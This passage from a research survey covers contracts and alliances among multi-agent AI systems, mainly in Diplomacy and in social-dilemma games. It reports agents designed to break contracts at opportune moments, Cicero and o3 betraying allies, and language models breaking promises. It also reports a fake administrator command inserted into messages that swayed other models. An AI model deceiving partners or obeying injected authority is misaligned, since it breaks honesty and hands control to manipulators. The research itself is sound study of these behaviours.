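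Under Propose-Choose, a contract specifies what every unit of both players will do on the next turn. Each player first proposes one contract to each of the other six, so it can have up to 12 to choose from, six that it proposed and six that it received. It then chooses a contract with one partner, and the two have an agreement only if both choose the same contract. A player can also say that it would accept either its own proposal or its partner's. If both players say so but prefer different versions, the program picks one at random. Each player can sign only one contract per turn, so a player who proposes a lopsided deal will probably lose the partner to somebody with a better offer.

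### Finding contracts by simulation

The agents in Gifting learned to negotiate, but the Diplomacy agents negotiate using algorithms that don't learn. Kramár and colleagues started with two neural networks from earlier work on no-press Diplomacy, which had been trained to imitate human games and then improved by reinforcement learning. The policy network generates plausible orders, and the value network estimates each player's chance of winning from a given position. The researchers froze both networks and added algorithms that use them to compare possible contracts.

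Agents decide whether to offer peace contracts using an algorithm called Restriction Simulation Sampling. Suppose France is deciding whether to offer peace to Germany. It draws many samples of plausible orders for all seven players, works out the resulting positions, and averages its own estimated chance of winning. It then repeats the calculation with peace in force, redrawing only the French and German orders that would violate it. If France's average is higher with peace, it makes the offer. Reusing the other orders makes the comparison more precise, since the two averages then differ mainly because of the contract.

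Contracts over complete sets of orders need a longer search, called Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling:

1. The agent samples many possible sets of orders for itself and for a potential partner. It keeps those that score best on a weighted sum of both players' chances of winning, with less weight on the partner's.
2. It combines each of its own remaining sets of orders with each of the partner's. Every combination is a possible contract.
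3. It simulates the other players' moves to estimate what each contract would be worth to both sides, and what both could expect without a deal.
4. It proposes the contract with the highest Nash bargaining score, and repeats the process for the other five players.

When it has to choose among the contracts on the table, the agent uses the same scores.

### The Nash bargaining solution

Two players may both gain from several contracts but prefer different ones. The Nash bargaining solution, named after John Nash, selects the contract that maximises the product of their gains over what each would get without a deal. If a contract gives the players $d_1$ and $d_2$, and they would get $d_1^0$ and $d_2^0$ without it, the solution is

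$$\arg\max_{(d_1,\,d_2)} \;(d_1 - d_1^0)^+\,(d_2 - d_2^0)^+$$

where the plus signs mean that a loss counts as zero. Suppose France has a 10% chance of winning without a deal and Germany has 20%. The table gives three invented contracts, with gains in percentage points.

| Contract | France's chance | Germany's chance | Product of gains | Product if Germany could get 24% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
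| X | 20% | 22% | 10 × 2 = 20 | 0 |
| Y | 16% | 26% | 6 × 6 = 36 | 6 × 2 = 12 |
| Z | 12% | 32% | 2 × 12 = 24 | 2 × 8 = 16 |

The solution is Y, although Z would give the pair the highest combined chance of winning. Maximising a product favours balanced gains, which makes sense for an agent that needs the other side to accept.

The last column shows why alternatives matter. If Germany could reach 24% by allying with Russia, it would reject X, and the solution would move from Y to Z, which is better for Germany. So when an agent calculates the no-deal values, it has to account for the deals its partner could make with other players. Mutually Beneficial Deal Sampling does this by simulating the negotiations among all seven players over several rounds. In each round, it finds the best deal for every pair and moves each player's no-deal value part of the way towards what that player could get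 from someone else. If it moved the values all the way, the simulated players could keep switching partners forever.

Kramár and colleagues chose this solution because it never selects a contract when another would be better for both sides, treats the two sides alike, and doesn't depend on the units in which they measure their gains. These properties don't determine the formula on their own, so Nash also required that removing contracts the players wouldn't have chosen anyway should not change the outcome. The solution is fair only between the two signatories. The chances of all seven players add up to 100%, so the 12 points that France and Germany gain under contract Y must come from the other five, whose losses aren't counted in the formula.

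### Results with binding contracts

Kramár and colleagues ran 10,000 games that mixed one to six negotiating agents with agents that couldn't communicate. Negotiators won up to 2.49 times as often as the others under Propose-Choose, and up to 1.56 times as often under Mutual Proposal. The negotiators' advantage grew with their number, because each had more possible partners.

Both kinds of agent used the same networks and the same method for selecting moves, so we can attribute the difference to the contracts. The reason Propose-Choose did better than Mutual Proposal is less clear, because the protocols differ both in how players reach agreement and in what they can agree on. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that Mutual Proposal might do better with other kinds of contract than peace contracts.

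Each negotiator gained less than the ratio of 2.49 suggests. With seven identical players, each would win about 14.3% of games. If six negotiators each win 2.49 times as often as the one silent player, they win about 15.6% each and the silent player wins 6.3%. The silent player therefore loses more than half of its chance of winning. The negotiators gain little over an equal share because they also compete with one another.

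These experiments show that two-party contracts are valuable even in a game with an enormous number of possible moves. But they don't show that independent learners could discover such contracts, because the agents already had strong networks, could use the rules to simulate the next turn, and followed a negotiating strategy that the researchers gave them.

### Agents that break their contracts

The agents in these first games had to keep their contracts, whereas people playing Diplomacy can break their agreements. Kramár and colleagues therefore introduced "deviators", agents that sign contracts like ordinary negotiators but may break them.

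A Simple Deviator chooses its moves as if it had never signed, without taking into account that its partner will keep the contract. A Conditional Deviator simulates the next turn assuming its partner will comply, compares the best move that breaks the contract with the best move that keeps it, and breaks the contract whenever it expects any gain from doing so.

Simple Deviators clearly outperformed honest negotiators, and Conditional Deviators won two to three times as often as honest negotiators did. At a ratio of three, a lone deviator among six honest negotiators would win a third of all games. The honest agents were easy to exploit because they planned their moves assuming their partners would comply, so they had no reason to guard a border against a player who had promised peace. When a contract covered complete sets of orders, the deviator also knew exactly what its partner's units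 would do. Honest agents would even sign again with a player who had betrayed them on the previous turn.

### Retaliation

When agents broke a contract in Gifting, the program fined them. In Diplomacy, Kramár and colleagues left enforcement to the players and tested two kinds of defensive agent. Both act as ordinary negotiators until a partner breaks a contract with them, so they lose nothing in games where everyone is honest.

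A Binary Negotiator stops dealing with the offender for the rest of the game. A Sanctioning Agent tries to make the offender lose. It normally chooses the move that gives it the highest chance of winning, $V_i$, but after a breach by player j it maximises

$$V_i - \alpha V_j$$

The experiments used α = 1, which means that the agent gives equal weight to raising its own chance of winning and lowering the offender's. Suppose one move would leave the agent with a 20% chance and the offender with 30%, while another would leave the agent with 15% and the offender with 20%. Subtracting the offender's chance from the agent's gives scores of −10 and −5 points, so the agent picks the second move, which lowers its own chance by 5 points and the offender's by 10.

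Refusing to deal with offenders greatly reduced the advantage of Conditional Deviators, and in some line-ups reversed it, but deviators could still have an advantage when few of the other players were Binary Negotiators. Sanctions worked better. Whenever Sanctioning Agents made up at least four of the seven players, and so outnumbered the deviators, a deviator won much less often than a Sanctioning Agent. Sanctioning Agents retaliate only against players who have broken a contract with them, so a deviator faces more retaliation when it betrays many of them, and less when few are in the game.

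### Waiting for the right moment

Conditional Deviators are a weak test of these defences because they break contracts for the slightest advantage and so provoke retaliation early in the game. Kramár and colleagues therefore designed a Learned Deviator, which keeps every contract until betrayal looks both profitable and safe.

It considers two quantities. One is how much its chance of winning would rise immediately if it broke the contract. The other measures how much it has to fear from retaliation:

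$$\psi = \min\big(V_j,\; 1 - V_i - V_j\big)$$

Here $V_i$ is the deviator's chance of winning after the betrayal, and $V_j$ is that of its strongest contract partner. If the deviator would have 60% and the partner 10%, ψ is 10%, since the partner is too weak to do much damage. If both would have 30%, ψ is 30% and betrayal is dangerous. If the deviator would have 45% and the partner 50%, ψ is only 5%. The partner is strong, but it already has good reason to fight the deviator as its only serious rival, so a betrayal changes little.

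The deviator starts breaking contracts on the first turn in which the gain is above one threshold and ψ is below another. The researchers tried different pairs of thresholds, played over 40,000 games with each pair against six Sanctioning Agents, and picked the best pair. The agent is therefore "learned" only in the sense that they tuned two numbers, and it didn't work out for itself how to deceive anyone.

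| | Mutual Proposal | Propose-Choose |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts the deviator kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn of the betrayal | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games with a betrayal | 101 turns | 110 turns |
| Share of those games that the deviator won | 53.1% | 52.6% |
| Advantage over a Sanctioning Agent | 1.7% | 1.0% |

Sanctions thus reduced a large advantage for contract-breakers to a tiny one. A contract-breaker that wins 1.7% more often than each of its six opponents wins about 14.5% of games instead of 14.3%. Even this edge is uncertain, because chance alone would typically shift the ratio of win rates by more than one percentage point in 40,000 games, and choosing the best of several settings afterwards tends to exaggerate its advantage.

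Kramár and colleagues describe communication in these games as almost entirely truthful. That is correct if every contract counts equally, but a routine promise on turn 10 matters less than one whose breach decides the game. A partner who relied on the 99.8% figure would be least safe when the contract mattered most. Human players also tend to keep their promises until one crucial betrayal late in the game. Kramár and colleagues suggest that the game itself rewards this, since anyone who wants to win can profit from attacking an ally who can no longer respond.

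Without contracts, cooperation in Gifting unravels from the last chip backwards. Diplomacy has no fixed last turn, which may be why cooperation can survive for most of the game.

### Why sanctions are not fully stable

Sanctions also have to be worth carrying out. In the example above, the Sanctioning Agent loses 5 points and the offender loses 10, so the five bystanders gain 15 points between them without doing anything. After a betrayal, a purely self-interested agent would do better to ignore the betrayal and maximise its own chance of winning, so its threat would be empty, like the chain store's threat of a ruinous price war. The threat works in these experiments because the researchers programmed the agents to carry it out.

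If the agents could keep learning, they might gradually abandon the policy of punishing broken contracts. Punishing sets the punisher back, so an agent gains by stopping, especially when contracts are often broken. As fewer agents punish, breaking a contract becomes less risky. Kramár and colleagues concluded that a population of Sanctioning Agents is only close to an equilibrium. They contrast this with the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where cooperation can be fully stable because the same players keep meeting. They suggest that playing several games against the same opponents would strengthen the incentive to cooperate, and that reputations or something like a court might too.

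### Agents that negotiate in ordinary language

Most Diplomacy agents since then have played without communication, as *DipLLM* does, or negotiated in ordinary language with nothing to enforce their promises. Even silent players can share an understanding of which moves are hostile. In *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the expert player Zijlstra recalls a no-press game in which Diplodocus, an agent Meta introduced in 2022, moved into one of his home supply centres early on. Human players would often treat such a move as an act of war.

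Meta's Cicero, also from 2022, combined a language model with a strategic planner and competed successfully with people in full-press games. Its developers described it as "largely honest and helpful" and said it would never intentionally backstab an ally. *AI Deception* (2023) disputes this, citing game transcripts in which Cicero broke deals it had agreed to and turned on allies once they no longer helped it to win. If an agent recalculates its best move each turn and nothing binds it to its promises, it may break one as soon as the position changes, even if it didn't plan to when it made the promise.

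*Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) measured how often general-purpose language models with no special training for the game break their promises. Each model played France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o, another language model, identified France's promises in the negotiations, and a second copy checked whether France's next orders kept them. The average rate of broken promises ranged from 35.2% for Gemini-2.5-Flash to 51.2% for Kimi-K2, and it depended heavily on what the model had promised.

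| Share of promises broken | Neutrality | Defence | Joint attack | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 10% | 19% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 25% | 34% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 23% | 29% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 30% | 49% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models have some understanding of strategic disadvantage, because they keep the promises that are easy to keep and break those that would restrict them most. Incompetence could produce a similar pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but it has to write a correct order for the right unit to keep a promise of support. The judges counted failures to act as broken promises, and general-purpose models seldom ordered support and often got the order wrong when they did. In Gifting too, agents first signed the contracts that were easiest to fulfil. The promise-breaking rates are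 therefore poor evidence of deliberate betrayal, although an ally relying on the promised support loses it either way.

The measurements are also rough. Three runs of the judge on the same 50 messages agreed 84% of the time, which is only moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may be more reliable.

Some models seem to treat their alliances as a constraint. OpenAI's o3 kept unusually good relations with its neighbours even as its army grew. In full-press games, where players can negotiate, it scored about the same as Kimi-K2, but it scored clearly higher than Kimi-K2 when Duffy and colleagues removed communication. They had suspected that good relations made o3 reluctant to take territory from its allies. The result fits that explanation, though it could also mean that Kimi-K2 gains more from talking. Every's *Would Your LLM Ever Lie to You*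 describes a separate set of games in which o3 kept up false alliances for dozens of turns before betraying its partners. Selected episodes like these can show that a model is capable of a long deception, but not how often it attempts one.

People form useful alliances in Diplomacy without enforcement. Li, Ng and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy*, used a language model to label negotiating tactics in many online games between people. Of the eight tactics, discussing specific moves correlated most strongly with gaining supply centres in the same year (0.24). The correlation is modest, and successful players may have more allies to discuss moves with.

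Retaliation is also less reliable in language-based games. Unlike Sanctioning Agents, which never forgive, language models sometimes let an offender talk its way back into favour. Duffy and colleagues set up a position in which six copies of Mistral-Small all regarded Turkey as an enemy, and gave other models playing Turkey one round of negotiation to change their minds. Lies and apologies worked better than appeals to reason, fairness or empathy. Lies succeeded in 11% of attempts, and a fake administrator's command inserted into Turkey's messages succeeded in 31%. Models stronger than Mistral-Small may be harder to fool, but if offenders can escape punishment this way, they have less reason to keep their promises.

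## How do contracts that transfer payoffs differ from contracts that fix actions?

The contracts in Gifting and Diplomacy specify what each signatory must do. A payment contract lets the signatories choose their actions and transfers reward between them based on those choices. It resembles the fines in Gifting, except that the partner receives the money, so the total payoff doesn't change.

Christoffersen and colleagues developed payment contracts for learning agents. They illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a player who defects pays 1.5 to the other. With payoffs of R = −1, S = −3, T = 0 and P = −2, the contract has this effect:

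| First player | Second player | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | −1, −1 | −1, −1 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −3, 0 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 0, −3 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| Defects | Defects | −2, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does. It yields −1 instead of −1.5 if the other player cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if the other player defects. If both defect, the two fines cancel. Greed and fear are both 1 in this game, so any fine above 1 would work. When both players cooperate, neither pays a fine.

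### Paying for unrewarded work

Christoffersen and colleagues object that nobody would agree to do unrewarded work, such as cleaning the river in Clean Up. A payment contract avoids this problem because it can pay the cleaner. It also only needs to count the pollution removed, so nobody has to program the cleaning itself.

Zhu and colleagues tested a game of favours in which a player can give up 1 so that the other gains 2. Plans had to cover several steps so that the players could take turns doing favours. With a payment contract, the player who receives the favour can pay 1.5 for it, and both gain 0.5 immediately.

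Payments have drawbacks too. Zhu and colleagues point out that changing agents' rewards may not be feasible in practice. Diplomacy players, for instance, can't hand over part of their chance of winning. Agents with payment contracts also have to learn how to respond to the new incentives, whereas masking makes even an untrained agent do what it promised.

Writing the contract can be laborious too. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) note that an agent may have to decide which contracts it would accept for every combination of actions in every situation. Paying for individual actions raises the same problem, so they suggest that agents instead commit once, before the game, to give each other fixed shares of their future rewards. Suppose bakeries A and B give each other a share s of their customers. If B helps, A gets 45 by helping and 55(1 − s) + 20s by refusing, so helping is better if s is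 above 2/7, or about 29%. The same share makes helping worthwhile if B refuses, because each bakery then has a large enough stake in the other's success.

### Why every equilibrium is jointly optimal

In Christoffersen and colleagues' scheme, one designated agent proposes a contract before the game starts. The contract binds all the agents if every other agent accepts it; otherwise, they play the original game. They prove that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this extended game achieves the highest possible total reward.

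This result is stronger than the one for Zhu and colleagues' binding plans, which guarantee only that a good equilibrium exists in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

The theorem assumes that the game is fully observable and that the available contracts are varied enough. The second assumption matters because the proof relies on finding a suitable contract for any game. Let $W^*$ be the highest possible total reward, and let $v_i$ be what agent i would get without a contract. Agent i accepts only if it expects at least $v_i$, so the proposer, agent 1, can get at most

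$$W^* - \sum_{i \neq 1} v_i$$

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract that does two things. It fines anyone who departs from the jointly optimal plan, heavily enough that nobody wants to, and it adds fixed payments that leave each of the other agents with exactly $v_i$. If the total fell short of $W^*$, the proposer could switch to a contract of this kind, pay everyone else slightly more than before and still keep more for itself. An outcome with a lower total therefore can't be an equilibrium. (The argument also requires each of the others to treat its own answer as decisive. Two agents could otherwise both reject a good contract because each expected the other to.)

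The contract solves the dilemma for the pair, but the proof also shows that the proposer takes the whole gain. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, each player gets −2 without a contract, and the best total for the two is −2. The proposer can add a payment of 1 from the other player to itself and get −2 − (−2) = 0, which is as much as it could have got by defecting on a cooperator. The other player still gets −2.

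Adding a second proposer to make the division fairer can break the theorem, as Christoffersen and colleagues show with an example. A fair-minded third party could set the terms instead. In *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types*, Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026) trained a principal (an agent that offers contracts to the others) to promote fairness. It learned contracts that equalised outcomes in a social dilemma without reducing overall performance. Self-interested agents in a contest would still have to find such a principal and agree to use it.

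### Training agents to use payment contracts

Agents that are still learning can't tell how good a contract is. A fine that would make everyone better off looks useless to agents that haven't yet learned to respond to it, so they may reject it and never find out. Christoffersen and colleagues address this with Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which has two phases:

1. The agents play under randomly chosen contracts and learn how to act under each.
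2. The agents learn which contracts to propose and accept, now that they can judge what each would lead to.

Like the trembling hand in Gifting, the first phase gives agents experience of contracts they would not have chosen.

The researchers tested payment contracts in three multi-step games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more of them remain, so agents that pick a patch bare hurt everyone. Contracts fined agents for taking apples from sparse patches. In Cleanup, the Clean Up game described earlier, contracts paid agents for removing pollution. In Emergency Merge, an ambulance is stuck behind ordinary cars where two lanes join, and a contract could reward the cars for letting it through.

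Contracts raised the total reward in these games, except in Harvest with two agents and in a simpler public goods game. In Harvest, perhaps two agents don't pick apples fast enough for restraint to matter much. The public goods result is harder to dismiss, because free-riding is the standard problem that contracts of this kind should solve.

The experiments also gave the agents much less to discover than the theorem might suggest. The researchers wrote the rule that triggered a payment, and the agents only had to settle the amount. In Harvest, writing that rule required knowing that sparse patches are the problem, which is much of the solution. *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues, 2024) proves that a richer set of contracts leads to higher welfare, even when agents can't observe everything. But a richer set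 also takes longer to explore, so the designer has to balance welfare against exploration time. Other researchers have begun to automate this part of the design. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) presents a search method that efficiently finds workable contracts in social dilemmas.

### Why one-sided promises can backfire

Requiring everyone's consent may matter even when a contract only pays people. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; final version 2005) studies games in which all players can bind themselves to make payments before they act, without asking the recipients. It finds that the outcome is not always efficient, even when everyone has complete information and contracts cost nothing to write.

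Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, explain the problem with a lopsided version of Chicken:

| | Player 2 swerves | Player 2 goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 swerves | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 goes straight | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The highest total payoff is 3, when only Player 1 swerves. But Player 1 can promise Player 2 a payment of 20 in that case. If Player 2 goes straight, swerving then leaves Player 1 with −19, which is worse than the crash. Player 1 will therefore go straight whatever Player 2 does. This makes the promise a threat, and Player 2 does best to swerve, so Player 1 never pays the 20. Player 1 gets 2 instead of 1, Player 2 gets 0 instead of 2, and the total falls to 2.

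A player's "solo payoff" in a two-player game is what that player could secure if only they could make promises. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* reports Jackson and Wilkie's result that an equilibrium of the original game survives only if it gives both players enough compared with their solo payoffs. In the Chicken example, Player 1's solo payoff is 2, so the equilibrium that gives Player 1 only 1 doesn't survive.

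A player can also promise too little. In another of Geffner and colleagues' examples, both players get 0 if they choose A, both get −2 if they choose differently, and if both choose B, Player 1 gets 10 and Player 2 gets −3. Without payments, they both choose A. Switching to B together would raise their total payoff from 0 to 7, enough to make both better off. But Player 1 needs to promise only slightly more than 1 to make B the better choice for Player 2 when Player 1 chooses B. If they then both choose B, Player 2 ends up with about −2, which is worse than the 0 it would get without the promise.

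A veto would protect Player 2 by letting either player cancel all the promises after they are made and return to the original game. Player 2 would cancel a payment of 1 but could accept a payment of 6, which leaves Player 1 with 4 and Player 2 with 3. Geffner and colleagues consider such a veto unrealistic because it lets a player void someone else's binding promise. They propose instead that players promise small amounts over several rounds. For example, Player 1 could promise 1 in each of six rounds. Either player can stop the process after any round, but the promises already made remain in force.

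The small steps matter because each promise is too small to stop both players choosing A from being an equilibrium. If Player 1 stops early, they both choose A as punishment, and Player 1 gets 0 instead of 4. Geffner and colleagues prove that, apart from some degenerate cases, the same approach can achieve any division of the highest total payoff that makes every player strictly better off than in a given equilibrium of the original game. The approach doesn't ensure that players will settle on one of these divisions, and they may disagree about which to choose.

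*Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies payment promises in games where one player advises another. It compares promises made by one side, by both sides at once, and by each side in turn.

### How much should a partner pay?

Coco values, short for "cooperative/competitive", give two players a definite answer to how they should divide the gain. They assume binding agreements and side payments. If $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the two payoffs, Player 1's coco value is

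$$\max \frac{u_1 + u_2}{2} \;+\; \operatorname{minimax} \frac{u_1 - u_2}{2}$$

and Player 2's is the first term minus the second. The first term is half of the highest total the pair can achieve. The second is the value of a zero-sum game in which each player tries to outdo the other, and it adjusts the equal split in favour of whoever would win that fight.

In the lopsided Chicken game, the highest total payoff is 3 and neither player can force an advantage over the other, so each should get 1.5. To reach that split, Player 1 swerves, and Player 2 goes straight and pays 0.5 to Player 1. In the second example, each player gets 3.5 after Player 1 pays 6.5 to Player 2. Both splits are much fairer than those that one-sided promises or a single proposer would produce.

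In *Coco-Q*, Sodomka, Hilliard and colleagues (2013) extended these values to games whose state changes over time and proved that a simple variant of Q-learning converges to them. A pair of agents can therefore learn how to cooperate and how much each should pay. But the method fixes in advance how the payoff is divided, so Coco-Q doesn't show that agents pursuing only their own rewards would agree to that division.

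### Committing to a plan without paying

Zhu and colleagues' binding plans involve no payments and take effect only if every agent accepts them. The researchers call this arrangement a Markov commitment game and train agents for it with differentiable commitment learning.

Each agent learns separate policies for making proposals, deciding whether to commit, and acting when there is no agreement. Unlike independent learners, these agents follow the gradient through the others' policies, so each can work out how changing its proposal would affect the chance that the others accept. Agents have access to one another's policies in the centralised version and estimate them from experience in the decentralised version.

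Zhu and colleagues compared their method with independent learners, MOCA, a mediator, and a constrained version of the mediator, running each method ten times. The mediator was a separate agent trained to maximise the group's total reward, while the other agents learned to maximise their own.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, with the payoffs from the table at the start of this section, only the paper's own agents converged to full cooperation. They learned to reject any plan in which they would cooperate with a defector, and they defected whenever a plan failed. The unconstrained mediator came second, while the constrained one settled on neither cooperation nor defection. Independent learners and MOCA both ended in mutual defection after only a few rounds of training.

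MOCA failed here even though any fine above 1 would have solved this game. Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure to the lack of hand-written rules and a specific choice of contracts. If they are right, MOCA depends heavily on a designer who already knows roughly what the contract should look like.

The second test was a game on a row of four squares, with an agent starting at each end. For each square an agent advances, it gains 1 per step and the other agent loses 2. Both get 0 if they stay at home, but each loses 3 per step if both cross the whole row. Zhu and colleagues' agents learned to stay at home, and none of the other methods converged to this.

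The methods in these comparisons also learn differently, so the results don't show that fixing actions is better than transferring reward. MOCA agents learn independently, while Zhu and colleagues' agents account for one another's policies. A fairer test would train agents to agree on payments with the same learning rule that agents used to agree on plans.

Zhu and colleagues call the game with favours "purely conflicting", but each favour raises the players' total payoff, so taking turns creates something to share. No plan for all the players can do this in a constant-sum game, where the total is fixed.

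### The outsider's veto

The theorem behind payment contracts is trivially true in a constant-sum game. Every outcome has the same total payoff, so every outcome is jointly optimal, including the one in which all the players in Gifting throw their chips away. The theorem holds whether or not anyone signs a contract, so it doesn't show that payment contracts help players form alliances.

Requiring everyone's consent also rules out an alliance. Suppose each player i expects $v_i$ without a contract and $u_i$ with one. Each accepts only if $u_i \ge v_i$, but the total is fixed:

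$$\sum_i u_i = \sum_i v_i$$

If any player gained from a contract, another would have to lose and would refuse it. So $u_i = v_i$ for every player, and a contract that needs everyone's consent can't benefit anyone.

In the one-chip version of Gifting, C would veto an exchange of chips between A and B. A and B could offer C compensation, but C would want its full 1/3 back, which is everything they had gained.

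This applies both to contracts that fix actions and to contracts that transfer reward. Zhu and colleagues' plans fail because the outsider won't commit. Geffner and colleagues' theorem covers only divisions that make everyone strictly better off, and a constant-sum game has none. A mediator that maximises total reward can't help either, because the total in such a game is fixed.

The outsider's veto is only as strong as the outcome that follows it, however. If A and B can ally without C, vetoing a three-way deal doesn't return C to an equal share. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* (2023) describes Coco-Q as a two-player version of the Harsanyi–Shapley value, which can take account of such threats. The value considers how much more each group of players could win than everyone outside it. Bakery A, for example, can hold its deficit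 to 30 customers on its own. With one partner it can win by 60 on average (90 with B and 30 with C), and all three together have 90. A's value is the average of these numbers:

$$\frac{-30 + 60 + 90}{3} = 40$$

A and B each get 40, and C gets 10. C might accept so little because an alliance between A and B would leave it with nothing. But that threat only works if A and B can form an alliance without C's permission.

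Replacing unanimity with a majority vote, which Christoffersen and colleagues leave to future work, would not be a good solution. In a constant-sum game, it would let any two of three players take the third player's entire payoff by binding the third to a contract it had rejected. An alliance needs a contract that binds the two players who sign it and leaves the third free to respond, as the contracts in Gifting do.

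Transfers can be useful in a contract of this kind. If C's behaviour stays fixed, A and B are in a two-player game where their combined payoff can rise from 60 to a maximum of 90, so the theorem applies to them. When only A can propose contracts, both bakeries help in every equilibrium. B transfers 15 customers to A, which leaves A with 60, B with 30 and C with none, the worst possible outcome for C.

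Payments can also secure alliances that contracts over single actions can't. In Odd One Out, if two partners choose opposite actions, one of them always wins the prize, but the outsider decides which one. If they agree to share their winnings equally, each can expect half the prize in every round, and neither can gain by changing its action. The outsider can still choose the winner, but its choice no longer affects how the partners divide the prize.

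The same idea could make more alliances useful in General Lotto games, where giving budget to an ally often raises the allies' combined payoff but leaves one of them worse off. The ally that gains could compensate the other from its winnings, if those winnings can be transferred.

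## Can learning agents ally without contracts?

Learning agents can ally without contracts, but in most experiments where they did, researchers had first changed the training to make reciprocity worth learning. Hughes and colleagues concluded from the Gifting game that reinforcement learning cannot create the reciprocity that alliances need "ex nihilo" (from nothing). Other researchers have since changed the rewards, the learning rule, the opponents and the make-up of the population. The strongest challenge to Hughes and colleagues' conclusion comes from economics, where pricing programs that learn only from their own profits have kept prices high without such changes.

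### Not knowing who is a friend

Suppose an agent plays the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents it can't tell apart. Half of them always defect, and half play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. The agent does best by copying its opponent's moves, so it learns to do that. Independent learners seldom learn this from each other, because they drift towards defection together.

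*Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (Baker, 2020) produced the missing variety by randomising how much agents value each other's rewards. Before each training game, the program divides the agents into random groups and makes each agent's reward a random mixture of its own and its group's. Each agent sees only a noisy record of who shares rewards with whom, and the record is noisier for some agents than for others. An agent that doesn't know whether another shares its rewards has to judge by the other's behaviour.

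Baker then tested the agents in the original game, where each agent received only its own reward and knew this. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 2, S = −2, T = 4 and P = 0, agents trained only on their own rewards always defected. Agents trained with random relationships cooperated with each other. They also defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated, so their cooperation depended on the other player's behavior. Reciprocity never appeared when group members shared rewards equally and knew their relationships exactly.

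In a version with three agents, two played at a time while the third watched. Agents trained with uncertainty usually treated a stranger according to how it had treated others. Tracking a reputation over several encounters was harder, and agents managed it only if they had also trained often against earlier versions of themselves.

Two more games test whether agents can form teams. In Prisoner's Buddy, five players each choose another player or nobody. Two players who choose each other each get a reward of 2. A player whose choice isn't returned loses 2, and the player it chose gains 1. Agents trained on their own rewards formed no pairs and earned nothing, whereas Baker's agents paired off and mostly kept the same partner for the whole game. They had solved the problem of whom to trust first, which three equal players also face in Gifting. But each new pair in Prisoner's Buddy adds 4 to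 the total reward, so pairs don't win at anyone's expense.

Agents in the game Oasis come closer to forming an alliance against an outsider. Three agents in a simulated physical world need food to survive and can attack each other, and there is only enough food for two. When the agents were trained on their own rewards, the three died about equally often. After training with uncertain relationships, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in a game, which suggests that the other two had teamed up against it. Learning this took millions of games, and agents that Baker assigned to a fixed team of two still did better.

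So agents can form an alliance without a contract, even when each pursues only its own reward. But they learned to do this in games where helping a group member often directly increased the helper's own reward. Baker didn't test whether the alliances would last through further training on selfish rewards alone.

### Shaping how a partner learns

Opponent-shaping methods, starting with LOLA in 2018, let a learner account for how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns.

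Shaping can't work if the two bakeries meet only once, because B then loses 10 customers by helping however often A helps, so A can't influence what B learns. If they meet repeatedly, A can make its help depend on B's last move, which gives B a reason to help. LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. But the computation LOLA needs grows with the square of the number of parameters, which makes it impractical for language models.

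Piche and colleagues therefore adapted a cheaper method called Advantage Alignment. An agent's advantage, $A_t$, is how much better an action at step t turned out for it than expected. Ordinary policy-gradient learning reinforces an action in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment reinforces Agent 1's action in proportion to

$$A^1_t \;+\; \beta\gamma\,A^2_t \sum_{k<t} \gamma^{\,t-k} A^1_k$$

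where $A^2_t$ is the partner's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the strength of the extra term. The sum measures how well Agent 1 has done lately. If it has done well, the extra term reinforces actions that benefit the partner. If it has done badly, the extra term reinforces actions that hurt the partner.

The table gives average rewards per round in the coin-dividing game. Greedy agents trained on their own rewards, and cooperative agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards.

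| First agent | Second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative | Greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | Cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| Cooperative | Cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |

The agents trained with Advantage Alignment gave up some of the gains from full cooperation but lost little to greedy opponents. When Piche and colleagues removed the method's extra term, the agents became greedy in every run. Even with the term, they became greedy in two of eight runs. With a different language model, Olmo 3, all three runs broke down and produced malformed text.

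This is a weak counterexample to the 2020 claim. The researchers wrote reciprocity into the learning rule, so the agents didn't have to discover it. Each agent also needs its partner's advantage estimates during training, which rival firms would be unlikely to share.

### Training against varied opponents

Weis and colleagues challenge the claim more directly, because they got cooperation from the method that failed in Gifting. Each agent still learned from its own rewards, but trained partly against fixed opponents with randomly drawn strategies.

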